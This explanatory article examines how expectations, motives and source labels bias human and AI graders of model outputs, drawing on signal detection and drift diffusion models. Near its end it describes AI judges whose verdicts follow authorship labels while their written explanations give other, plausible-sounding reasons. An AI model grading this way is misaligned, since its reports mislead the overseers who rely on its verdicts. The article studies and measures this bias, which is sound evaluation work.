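# How motivation and expectation distort human and AI graders' judgments of model outputs

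## What graders do and when a verdict counts as distorted

A grader judges the quality of a language model's output, such as an essay, a computer program or a financial report. The grader may be a person or another AI model, and the verdict can be a pass or a fail, a score, or a choice between two outputs. Some verdicts are wrong because the grader lacks knowledge or skill. Others are wrong because the grader expected the output to be good, stood to gain from passing it, or never looked at the line with the mistake. Errors of the second kind depend on the grader's situation, so they can appear or disappear while the output stays the same.

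### Who grades, and where the verdicts go

Many human graders are crowd workers, whom developers hire through online platforms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's pre-release tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists these workers' tasks as choosing between outputs, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behavior. Specialist work needs expert graders, such as a physician for medical advice or an accountant for a set of accounts. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that human judgment has long been the standard against which researchers check other methods. But it is slow and expensive, and human graders often disagree.

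An AI judge is a language model that does the grading. The simplest kind reads only a prompt containing the output and the standard, then replies with a verdict. A survey by You et al. contrasts this kind with AI judges that can use tools to run code, open files or search the web before deciding. Tools matter when the verdict depends on a fact outside the prompt. An AI judge that only reads text cannot tell whether a program runs, or whether a stated drug dose matches the current prescribing information. But tools do not guarantee better verdicts. The survey compared five of the more active AI judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains.

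*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats for an AI judge's task: scoring a single response, picking the better of two, and scoring a response against a reference answer. The format affects how visible a small bias is. A bias of a tenth of a point is hard to notice on a ten-point scale, but it can reverse the choice between two outputs of nearly equal quality.

Developers use graders' verdicts to compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They also use verdicts as rewards in training, which makes the behavior that graders score highly more likely. A grader with a consistent bias can therefore pass it on to the model. Developers also use AI judges to filter training data.

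Developers also use verdicts to decide whether to release a model. For each of its latest models, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a separate AI judge scored the model's behavior on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, so a bias in the judge does the most harm when it favors one model over another. Outside testers also contribute to Anthropic's launch decisions. OpenAI stopped a launch in September 2026 because of test results. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, added that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

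### Expectation, motive and attention

Suppose a grader at an investment firm must pass or fail a model's one-page brief on a company's quarterly results. To pass, every figure must match the company's official filing and every calculation must be right. The brief gives revenue of $46 million, up from $40 million a year earlier. Both figures match the filing, but the brief calls this a rise of 12%. The true figure is 15%, since 46 divided by 40 is 1.15, so the correct verdict is a fail.

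The grader's expectation is what the grader believes about the brief's quality before examining it. Suppose a colleague mentions that the model got its last fifty briefs right, and the grader now expects no mistakes in this one. The colleague's remark is a cue, which is any information other than the output and the grading standard that raises or lowers the grader's expectation.

A directional motive is a reason to prefer one verdict over another regardless of the output's quality. For example, a grader has a reason to want a pass if their own team built the model and a fail would delay its launch. An accuracy motive is a reason to want the verdict to be correct, whichever way it goes. A grader has one if an auditor will repeat the check and ask about any mismatch. The same person can easily have both motives.

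Attention means which parts of the output the grader examines, and how closely. Late in the afternoon, a grader may compare both revenue figures with the filing, find that they agree, and miss the error because they never do the division. This grader may have no opinion of the model and no stake in the launch.

These words suit people better than they suit AI judges. An experimenter gives an AI judge an "expectation" by writing a cue into its prompt, and a "motive" by writing in some consequence of the verdict. Whether anything like belief or desire lies behind the response is a separate question, and an experiment on verdicts can leave it open. (Attention, in the sense used here, is also unrelated to the component of that name inside language models.)

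### Observer bias in science

Long before anyone graded a language model, scientists had found that expectations can distort judgments, a problem they call observer bias. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the influence of a data collector's beliefs on the outcome they record. The famous demonstration is Rosenthal and Fode's *The effect of experimenter bias on the performance of the albino rat* (1963), in which twelve psychology students ran sixty rats through a T-shaped maze ten times a day for five days. Some students believed their rats had been bred for skill at mazes, and others believed theirs came from dull stock, but the rats were ordinary and had been assigned at random. The students with the supposedly bright rats recorded better performance. The usual precaution is blind assessment, in which the person recording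 an outcome doesn't know which treatment the subject received. The James Lind Library's *A brief history of the evolution of methods* traces it to exorcism rites of the late sixteenth century. Medicine adopted it later, and it became part of the standard clinical trial after the Second World War. Holman and colleagues cite three meta-analyses of trials in which blind and non-blind assessors judged the same patients. The measured benefit of treatment was 27%, 36% and 68% larger without blinding. Even so, of 960 studies in five animal behavior journals, only 6.3% were blind.

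The students in the rat experiment both handled and timed the animals, which is a weakness that matters for grading. A student who expected a rat to do well may have treated it better and made it run faster, or may have stopped the clock sooner and changed only the record of its performance. Rosenthal and Fode framed the problem as one of unconscious influence on the subjects. A finished brief avoids this ambiguity because it stays the same however the grader feels about it.

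### The fixed-output test

We can test for distortion by holding the output and the standard fixed and changing only what the grader believes, wants or attends to. If the verdict changes by more than chance would explain, the change is a distortion. In symbols, let V(x, s, g) be the verdict on output x under standard s from a grader in state g. Distortion means that V(x, s, g₁) and V(x, s, g₂) differ by more than chance would explain.

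An experimenter can test an AI judge for distortion by running the same prompt twice with one line changed. Anthropic asked Claude models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behavior by AI models twice, once told that Claude had produced the transcript and once told that another developer's model had. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more lenient toward the supposed Claude transcripts by 0.1 points out of 10, a very small distortion. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) applies the same idea to choices between two responses. The experimenters attach a cue label to each response, record the AI judge's choice, then swap the labels and ask again. The "Verdict Shift Rate" is the share of choices that change, so a grader that ignored the labels would score zero.

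People are harder to test, because a grader who has already checked the brief remembers the 12%. Researchers can instead split graders at random into two groups, give each group a different cue, and compare how many pass the brief. They can also hide duplicates in a long series. In *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings*, participants scored clips of fish reflexes, and some clips appeared twice, once with the true time the fish had spent out of the water and once with a time 15 or 30 minutes too long. Most of the scores came from participants who expected more time in the air to weaken the reflexes. If that expectation had affected the scoring, the clips would have received lower scores when shown with the false times, but overall they did not.

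A grader can have an expectation without it affecting the verdict. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, list four conditions that make bias more likely: a loosely defined measure, a subject that is hard to see, a need for subjective assessment, and an observer with an interest in the result. By that account, a cue should influence a grader who is dividing 46 by 40 less than one who is deciding whether the brief's outlook for next year is "balanced".

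### Noise, taste and features of the output

Graders are not perfectly consistent. The same person may pass a brief in the morning and fail it after lunch, and an AI judge usually picks its words with some randomness, so identical prompts can produce different verdicts. This noise scatters verdicts in both directions and tends to average out over many of them, whereas a steady bias does not. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, stress that the usual measures of agreement between graders cannot separate the two. Larger samples help distinguish them. If 12 of 20 graders pass the brief with one cue and 9 of 20 with another, luck is a good explanation for the difference, but it isn't if the counts are 1,200 and 900 out of 2,000.

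Graders can also disagree because their tastes differ. One experienced grader may prefer briefs that open with cash flow, and another may prefer briefs that open with revenue. If the standard does not mention order, neither is mistaken, and they would disagree whatever they were told about the model. Strict and lenient graders differ in the same way. These are stable differences between people, while a distortion is a change within one grader or a difference between groups made similar by random assignment. Taste can still be distorted, for example if the grader who prefers cash flow first starts to favor revenue-first briefs after hearing that the head of the firm prefers them. The verdict has then changed for a reason outside the brief.

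Graders also react to the output itself. Dubois and colleagues list several such reactions that earlier studies found in AI judges, including preferences for longer answers regardless of quality and for certain writing styles and keywords. Rewarding padding is bad grading, and it may damage a benchmark more than any cue could. But these reactions fall outside the definition of distortion, because an experimenter has to change the output to produce them.

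A polished layout is a borderline case. If the brief has clean tables, a discreet color scheme and consistent decimal places, the grader may take these as signs of care, expect the arithmetic to be right, and skip the division. The layout is part of the output, so on a strict reading this is a reaction to a feature, like the preference for length. But it works through expectation, as the colleague's remark did. To separate the two readings, an experiment could give every grader the same polished brief and tell half of them that the firm's software automatically applies this layout to everything. If those graders catch the incorrect 12% figure more often, then the others' beliefs about the layout were affecting their verdicts, and that part of the effect is distortion by the strict definition.

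### Different or worse

A changed verdict is not always a worse one. A cue such as a warning that the model is bad at percentages may prompt a careless grader to do the division and correctly fail the brief. It is also reasonable to trust a model with a good record when a claim is hard to check. The fixed-output test shows that something other than the output and the standard affects the verdict. To show that this made the verdict worse, the experimenter needs to know the right verdict independently.

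The filing and a calculator are enough to check a verdict on the brief, and a test that runs the code can check a verdict on a computer program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends reference answers particularly for factual tasks where an AI judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Suppose a grader judges 80 of 100 briefs correctly without a cue, and a cue then changes 14 of the verdicts. Without a reference, an experimenter can report only that 14 verdicts changed. With one, the experimenter might find that 8 correct verdicts became wrong and 6 wrong ones became correct, so that accuracy fell only from 80% to 78%. Signal detection theory can also be used to measure separately how well a grader tells flawed outputs from sound ones and how readily the grader reports a flaw. Where no reference can exist, as with a choice between two decent poems, an experiment can show only that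 the verdict changed.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) shows why a change in score doesn't by itself prove bias. Its AI judges graded software that decides whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. Each judge saw the evidence and the software's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored from 0 to 10 how well justified the decision was. The researchers then flipped the displayed decision and left the evidence unchanged. Scores changed by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge and the software. But the judges were grading the decision itself, so if "match" is correct, a good grader should give "non-match" a much lower score. Ravideshik and Kejriwal therefore compared the scores with known correct answers. When the decision was shown, the judges' ability to tell correct decisions from incorrect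 ones ranged from 0.87 down to 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The bottom of that range does show a failure, because judges there mostly scored wrong decisions above right ones.

A grader can also pass the fixed-output test by giving every output a pass, since no cue will change its verdict. Experimenters can catch this by holding the standard fixed and changing the output. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an AI judge graded 493 pairs of responses. Each pair had the same conversation and grading criterion, but the second response was reversed so that the verdict should reverse too. The verdict reversed in only 37.7% of pairs. Ambiguous criteria or badly constructed reversals may explain some of the failures, but they would have to explain a great many to account for a rate this low. An AI judge like that could be unaffected by every cue and still be no use for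 grading the brief, because its verdict might not change if someone corrected the brief's figure from 12% to 15%.

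## How a verdict forms: three models of judgment

Three graders might pass the brief with the wrong growth rate for different reasons. One may have trusted the model too much, another may have had doubts but fails a brief only when certain, and a third may have skimmed the sentence with the error. It is hard to tell which from the verdict alone. Psychologists who study perception face a similar difficulty when a volunteer reports a light that never appeared, and they use mathematical models to infer the process behind people's answers. Three of these models apply to grading: Bayesian inference, which describes how a belief should change with evidence; signal detection theory; and the drift diffusion model, which also accounts for the time a decision takes.

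### Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a 75% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the grader gives that the output is sound before examining it, so they measure expectation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the output is sound, divided by its probability if the output is flawed. The posterior odds are the odds the grader should give after seeing the evidence.

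Suppose the grader hasn't done the division but thinks 12% looks a little low, and that such a doubt is three times as likely to arise with a flawed brief as with a sound one. The likelihood ratio is then 1/3. A grader who starts out 50% confident that the brief is sound has prior odds of 1 to 1 and ends with odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. A grader who starts at 90% has prior odds of 9 to 1 and ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. If both pass any brief they think is more likely sound than not, the first fails this one and the second passes it, even though they noticed the same thing and gave it the same weight.

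The second grader may be reasoning well. Suppose a model writes 1,000 briefs and gets 90% of them right, and the doubt arises for 20% of the 900 sound briefs and 60% of the 100 flawed ones. The grader then doubts 180 sound briefs and 60 flawed ones, so 75% of the doubted briefs are sound. But if the colleague's remark about fifty correct briefs was false and half of the model's briefs have mistakes, only 25% of the doubted briefs are sound.

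Strong evidence makes the starting belief nearly irrelevant. If the grader divides 46 by 40 and gets 1.15, the mismatch might be a thousand times more likely if the brief is flawed than if it is sound. The grader who began 90% confident that the brief was sound now has odds of 9 to 1,000 and should put the chance below 1%.

Expectation can also distort a verdict by being counted twice. Bayes' rule already includes it in the prior odds, and the likelihood ratio should not depend on it. But a trusting grader may think "this model is usually right, so I'm probably misremembering the figures" and treat the doubt as only 1.5 times as likely to arise with a flawed brief as with a sound one. The odds that the brief is sound are then 6 to 1, or 86%. Counting expectation twice is a mistake even when the model's good reputation is accurate.

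Pass-or-fail verdicts alone cannot show whether a grader has a high expectation or a low standard. *Introspective inference counteracts perceptual distortion* (Mihali, Broeker and colleagues, 2023) describes a perceptual decision as a comparison between the log posterior odds and a cutoff, which is zero for an unbiased observer. On that scale, the log prior odds are added to the evidence, so raising the prior odds from 1 to 9 has the same effect on every verdict as lowering the cutoff by log 9. A grader who starts out 90% sure that an output is sound therefore gives the same verdicts as one who starts at 50% and passes anything with more than a 10% chance of being sound.

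Asking about confidence can help show whether people have changed what they infer or only the answer they give. Mihali and colleagues had volunteers watch a rotating spiral, which makes a second spiral seem to turn the other way. The volunteers knew about the illusion. In some blocks they reported the motion they saw, and in others the motion they believed was really there. When reporting what they believed, they corrected for the illusion and often overcorrected. If they had only adjusted their answers at the last moment, their choices would have shifted but the pattern of their confidence would have stayed the same. Instead, confidence, response times and pupil size all fitted a change in what they inferred. A firm could likewise ask its graders for a probability as well as a verdict, since a grader who gives a brief a 10% chance of being sound and still passes it has an unusually low cutoff.

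### Signal detection

In signal detection theory, each output gives the grader an impression of how flawed it is, which the theory treats as a single number. Flawed outputs tend to produce higher numbers than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The grader flags an output when the number exceeds a cutoff. Flagging a flawed output is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. From the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F come two measures:

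d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average flawed output and the average sound one, measured in standard deviations of the grader's impressions. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between those averages. A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means the grader is reluctant to flag.

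Here are three graders who each judge 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs:

| Grader | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 20 | 1.7 | 0 | 160 |
| Reluctant | 60 | 7 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 153 |
| Less sensitive | 60 | 20 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 140 |

The reluctant grader and the less sensitive grader both miss 40 flaws, so a test that used only flawed outputs would rate them equal. They differ on the sound outputs, where the reluctant grader raises fewer false alarms than the neutral grader and the less sensitive grader does not. The reluctant grader has only moved the criterion, and still distinguishes good work from bad as well as the neutral grader does. A firm could tell the reluctant grader to flag more, but the same instruction would make the less sensitive grader raise more false alarms.

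The less sensitive grader's c of 0.3 reflects its lower sensitivity rather than a reluctance to flag flaws. Its false alarm rate of 20% puts its cutoff 0.84 standard deviations above the average sound output, the same place as the neutral grader's. But c is measured from the midpoint between the average sound output and the average flawed one, and that midpoint is lower for this grader because flawed outputs look more like sound ones to it.

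AI judges can also change their criterion without losing sensitivity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the prompt always contained a customer review that showed the problem. The researchers varied how much the recommending assistant wrote about its own checking, from nothing to a detailed walkthrough. A confident walkthrough made the judges more likely to reject recommendations. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, false alarms (rejections of correct recommendations) rose from 39% to 60%. The judges still caught nearly every error, but accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The criterion fell from −0.94 to about −1.6, so the judges needed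 less evidence to reject, while d' rose slightly from 2.4 to 2.7.

Labeling each review with its restaurant removed a large share of these false alarms, but in three of the five models they still increased as the walkthrough became more detailed. In the other two, both versions of Claude Opus, they hardly changed. The errors in this experiment were easy to catch, and with hit rates of 99% and above, a modest loss of sensitivity would have been hard to see. A confident account might still hide a subtler mistake.

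Part of c has nothing to do with the evidence. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as whether using a humidifier in a very dry room is a wise choice, then reversed the wording and asked whether it would be a mistake. A model that favors the word "No" seems too cautious with the first wording and too bold with the second. In four of the 16 models tested, the apparent caution came mostly from this preference for "No", while the other twelve were cautious even apart from it. An experimenter can test a grader the same way by asking "Is this brief free of errors?" in one run and "Does this brief contain an error?" in another. Dong and colleagues also warn that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no answers depends on the mix of examples in the test, so a c of 0.4 on one benchmark and 0.1 on another may not mean that the model became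 less cautious.

Both formulas assume that a grader's impressions of flawed outputs vary as much as impressions of sound ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a similar assumption on three small language models answering factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. With equal spreads, a plot of z(H) against z(F) would have a slope of 1, but the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. At a slope of 0.6, moving the criterion far enough to change z(F) by 1 also changes the calculated d' by 0.4, even though the grader's ability is unchanged. The slopes may differ for grading, but a small change in d' alongside a large change in c is weak evidence of a change in sensitivity.

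Even when the assumptions hold, hits and false alarms can't distinguish a change in how outputs look to the grader from a change in the grader's cutoff. Suppose a respected model's name makes every output look half a unit less flawed, and the grader keeps the same cutoff. Hits and false alarms then fall exactly as they would if the outputs looked the same and the cutoff rose by half a unit. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (Witthoft, Sha and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in judgments of faces. After staring at a happy face, people may call a neutral one sad because it looks sad to them or because they have changed their standard for calling a face sad. Experiments on motivation have the same ambiguity, since people who stand to gain from a verdict may see what they want to see or merely report it.

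### Evidence accumulation

The drift diffusion model treats a judgment as a running tally of noisy evidence. The tally begins at a starting point and moves until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each verdict. Kloosterman, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, use a version with a term for bias, which in simplified form is:

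change in tally = (v + b) × time + noise

The drift rate, v, is the average evidence per unit of time. For a grader, it would be positive when the output is sound and negative when it is flawed. The drift bias, b, is the same for every output. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* explains that the time from seeing something to responding also includes the time needed to take it in and make the response, which researchers estimate separately.

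Suppose a grader is deciding whether the brief's outlook for next year is balanced. Each sentence raises or lowers the tally, and the grader passes the outlook at +10 or fails it at −10. If the outlook is one-sided and its sentences average −1, a grader who starts at zero fails it after about ten sentences. A grader who expects good work might start at +4 and need about fourteen. Alternatively, the expectation might add half a point to every sentence, which raises the average to −0.5, and the grader then needs about twenty.

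Both biases make passes quicker and more common, and both delay a fail. A head start affects quick decisions most, because the evidence hasn't yet moved the tally far. A drift bias grows with every sentence, so it affects slow decisions too. Kloosterman and colleagues therefore use response speed to tell the two apart. A shifted starting point should add favored responses mainly among the fastest ones, while a drift bias should also add them among the slower ones. Moving both thresholds outward, so that the grader reads more before deciding, reduces the effect of a head start. This helps much less against a drift bias, and not at all if the bias outweighs the evidence. A grader who adds 1.5 points to each sentence of the one-sided outlook will tend to pass it however long it is.

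*The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* describes how a drift rate near zero leads to slow, nearly random choices, while thresholds closer together lead to faster responses with more errors. A tired grader who takes in little from each sentence would resemble the first case, and one rushing to finish would resemble the second.

### Where expectation enters

In several perceptual experiments, expectation affected the drift rather than the starting point. In *Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes*, Yon, Zainzinger and colleagues (2020) asked volunteers to tap with their index or middle finger. On half of the trials, a hand on a screen moved a finger very briefly, and the volunteers then reported whether a particular finger had moved. They expected the hand to move as their own did. Across three experiments with 96 people, they were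 more willing to report the expected movement (a lower criterion). They were also more sensitive to it in the first experiment, but not in the other two, in which arrows separately directed their attention.

The researchers then fitted drift diffusion models to the choices and response times. In all three experiments, a model with a drift bias fitted better than one with a shifted starting point. The evidence that the drift bias itself was higher for expected movements was weaker, with estimated probabilities of 82%, 96% and 90%.

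In *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate* (2024), Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues told 16 people that the next picture had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of showing a face, then showed them a noisy picture of a face or a car for a twentieth of a second. People answered "face" more often when the stated chance of a face was higher, whichever picture appeared. Choices and response times alone suggested that the cue changed both the starting point and the drift. When the researchers added recordings of brain activity that tracked how strongly each picture registered as a face or a car, the model fitted much better and the cue's effect was mainly in the drift.

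Other experiments had different results. In *Oscillatory signatures of monitoring and anticipatory strategies for probabilistic vs deterministic cues*, 54 people looked for grey circles in a checkerboard, and more predictive cues shifted their starting point. *Computational and neural signatures of pre and post-sensory expectation bias* reports that the model fit best when both the starting point and the drift could change. *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making* also favors a combination, and notes that several earlier studies had found only a starting-point effect. Expectation can clearly bias the drift, but the experiments don't show that it always does.

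A drift bias, which is a constant addition to the drift, can be explained in two ways, much like a change in c. The evidence may look more favorable, or the observer may count weaker evidence as favorable. In some blocks, Kloosterman and colleagues told 16 volunteers to report as many targets as possible and fined them for misses. In other blocks, they told the volunteers to report a target only when certain and fined them for false alarms. The instructions and fines changed the drift bias from about zero to 2.1, even though targets appeared equally often. The drift model fitted better than the starting-point model for 15 of the 16 people, but the researchers acknowledge that both fitted about equally well to the naked eye.

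Response times can narrow the possibilities. In the face experiment by Witthoft and colleagues, the six volunteers responded faster overall, and especially fast when choosing the expression opposite to the one they had been staring at. This didn't fit a purely visual change, which should have shifted choices and response times together. The researchers concluded that the faces looked different and that the volunteers had also changed how much evidence they needed for each answer.

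These decisions concern simple or briefly shown images, and people usually make them in about a second. A grader may spend ten minutes on a brief, rereading a paragraph and opening a calculator, so the total time covers dozens of small decisions. The drift diffusion model therefore describes a single quick check better than a whole review.

### Looking, weighing and reporting

A distortion can enter at three stages: what the grader looks at, how they weigh it, and what they report. If the colleague's praise led to a wrong pass, the grader may have skipped the division because they believed the model was reliable. They may instead have done a rough calculation, got something near 15%, and attributed the difference to rounding. Or they may have been sure that 12% was wrong but passed the brief anyway to avoid an argument with the colleague.

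None of the models covers all of this. Bayes' rule covers only the evidence the grader has collected. In signal detection, a failure to look can appear as a change in ability. Suppose the neutral grader examines only 75 of the 100 flawed outputs and 75 of the 100 sound ones, and passes the rest unread. At the usual rates this gives 60 hits and 15 false alarms, so d' falls from 1.7 to 1.3 and c rises from 0 to 0.4, even though the grader's sensitivity and criterion were unchanged on the outputs it read. Similarly, a low drift rate in the drift diffusion model may mean that the grader read the right passage and got little from it, or that the grader was reading the wrong passage.

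An experiment can separate the stages of judgment by recording each one. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One flashed red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time, and the player had between 2 and 15 presses before naming the odd one out. The researchers calculated how often an ideal player would have won with the same presses. The gap between the ideal player's win rate and the actual player's measured how badly the player had used the evidence. Any gap between the ideal player's win rate and the best possible score came from pressing the wrong buttons.

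Longer reasoning cut language models' losses from using evidence poorly by 10.9 percentage points on average, but cut their losses from choosing evidence poorly by only 3.0. Several models used evidence at least as well as the human players, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. If grading is similar, longer reasoning would help an AI grader more with using the evidence it already has than with deciding which file to open. The researchers also fitted a separate term for the tendency to favor certain buttons regardless of the evidence, a bias that is closer to the reporting stage.

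### What an experimenter can measure in an AI judge

Sensitivity and criterion require only verdicts on outputs of known quality, so they are as easy to calculate for an AI judge as for a person. A language model also provides a measure that people can't, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before writing one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probability of all the ways to write "yes" at the point of the verdict and divides it by the total for "yes" and "no". The result is a continuous score, which the verdict reduces to pass or fail. If a cue raises the probability of a pass from 75% to 90%, the odds triple, but the recorded verdict might not change. The score still mixes expectation, weighing and cutoff, and it is not the same as the judge's belief that the output is sound.

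In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs they compared. When the researchers forced a choice at that point, the judges mostly picked whichever response came first, and 89.7% of these choices flipped when the order was swapped. The figure was 47.5% when the judges could finish writing. But when a judge explains itself before giving a verdict, the verdict token only copies a decision already made in the explanation, according to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that reasoning before scoring often concentrates the probabilities on one score. An experimenter who wants a graded measure from such a judge can run the same prompt many times and count the passes.

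Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, is a poor way to adjust the criterion. In Cacioli's question-answering test, a higher temperature moved the criterion but also raised measured sensitivity, even though the models gave fewer correct answers.

The drift diffusion model transfers badly to AI judges because they have no real equivalent of a response time. The delay before an AI judge's answer depends on the hardware and on how much text it writes. The nearest substitute is the number of tokens it writes while reasoning. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning correlated with people's response times on the same items, after adjustment for item length. But *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cautions that such correlations don't establish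 that humans and AI use a similar process, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls token count a coarse measure of computation.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) raise a more direct objection in *Counting on Thinking*. They showed seven models a series of letters, one at a time, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. The models wrote much more when the series was longer, but only a little more when the two counts were close, which made the decision harder. Starting points and drift rates estimated from token counts would therefore mostly reflect how much material the judge had to read.

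The same experiment offers a better way to study weighing. Xue and colleagues estimated how much the letter at each position influenced the final answer. The last few letters counted far too much when the models answered immediately, but all positions counted almost equally when the models reasoned first. The models' internal attention did not reflect this change, since it stayed concentrated on the first and last letters in both cases.

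An experimenter could adapt the method to grading by planting errors in random lines of many copies of the brief and estimating how much each error lowers the odds of a pass. The experimenter could then repeat this with the colleague's praise in the prompt. If the praise makes each error count for less, it has changed how the judge weighs errors. If it raises the odds of a pass by the same factor with or without errors, it has acted like a higher prior or a lower standard. If an error in a particular line has no influence, the judge might have overlooked it or discounted it. When the judge uses tools, the experimenter can partly resolve this by checking the log of its actions. If the log contains no request for the company's filing, the judge didn't compare the revenue figures with it, even if its written explanation describes such a check.

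## Beliefs about who produced the output

The colleague's remark about fifty correct briefs at least described the model's past work. Graders often get less information, perhaps just a line above the output identifying its author as a person or an AI, an expert or a beginner, or a model with a famous name. Such a source label is a convenient cue for experimenters because they can change it without changing the output.

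### One bus ride, written twice

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same story in ninety-nine styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took thirty of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style, from sonnet to Cockney dialect. Graders chose which of the two versions better matched the style. Some graders saw no author labels, some saw the correct labels, and some saw them swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name.

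The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI text. The last three rows come from follow-up experiments, which used only AI judges.

| Graders and labels | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Shift, correct to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
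| AI models, "award-winning AI" against "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| AI models, "AI-authored" against "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| 14 AI models judging texts by 14 AI models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

Both people and AI models favored whichever text was labeled as human-written. The labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the 13 models' choices by 34.3, with all the models shifting in the same direction. Without labels, the models chose almost evenly between Queneau's texts and GPT-4's, and people slightly preferred GPT-4's, so an existing preference for Queneau's texts does not explain the effect.

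The 34.3-point figure probably overstates AI judges' bias toward human authorship as such. The original labels credited one text to Queneau, a celebrated author, and his translator, and called the other "AI-generated". Haverals and Martin reworded the labels twice to remove this advantage, and the shifts were then 19.6 and 23.1 points. They describe these as comparable in size to the original shift, but both are well below it, so some of the original effect probably came from Queneau's prestige or from the wording. The human participants never saw the reworded labels, so the finding that AI models were about 2.5 times as susceptible as people applies only to the original ones.

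The shifts also combine two effects, because swapping the labels helps one text and hurts the other. Among human graders, GPT-4's texts lost 7.5 points with correct labels and gained 6.2 with swapped labels, compared with no labels. A grader who scores one labeled output at a time should show an effect closer to one of these smaller ones.

The shift varied widely among the judges, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4 and were all old models by late 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo had by far the largest shift. Anthropic measured a far smaller one in Claude Mythos 5.1, but it used a different task and a different label, so the result doesn't prove that newer models no longer have the problem. Still, there is no good basis for assuming a 34-point shift in a current judge without testing it.

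### How the reasons change

The AI judges also had to explain their choices. In the last experiment in the table, each judge compared the same two texts under both sets of labels, and its choice changed in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. Haverals and Martin looked at which text each argument supported. When a judge discussed vocabulary or dialect spelling under both sets of labels, the argument switched from one text to the other 31% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. Most of the switches favored the text with the human label.

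The Cockney exercise had one of the largest reversals. Queneau's translator used heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4 mostly wrote standard English with some slang. In the first experiment, the judges chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped ones. With correct labels, Claude 3.5 Haiku praised the translator's phonetic spelling as a sign of commitment to the accent. With swapped labels, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible".

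Each judge wrote its explanation after choosing, so these passages may be justifications rather than the reasons for the choice. Anyone who checks an AI judge by reading its explanations could still be misled, because a verdict that follows the label can come with a sensible argument about spelling. *The Judge Who Never Admits* reports a similar problem. Its judges preferred responses labeled "human" to those labeled "LLM", and both to responses of unknown origin, but their explanations almost never mentioned the label.

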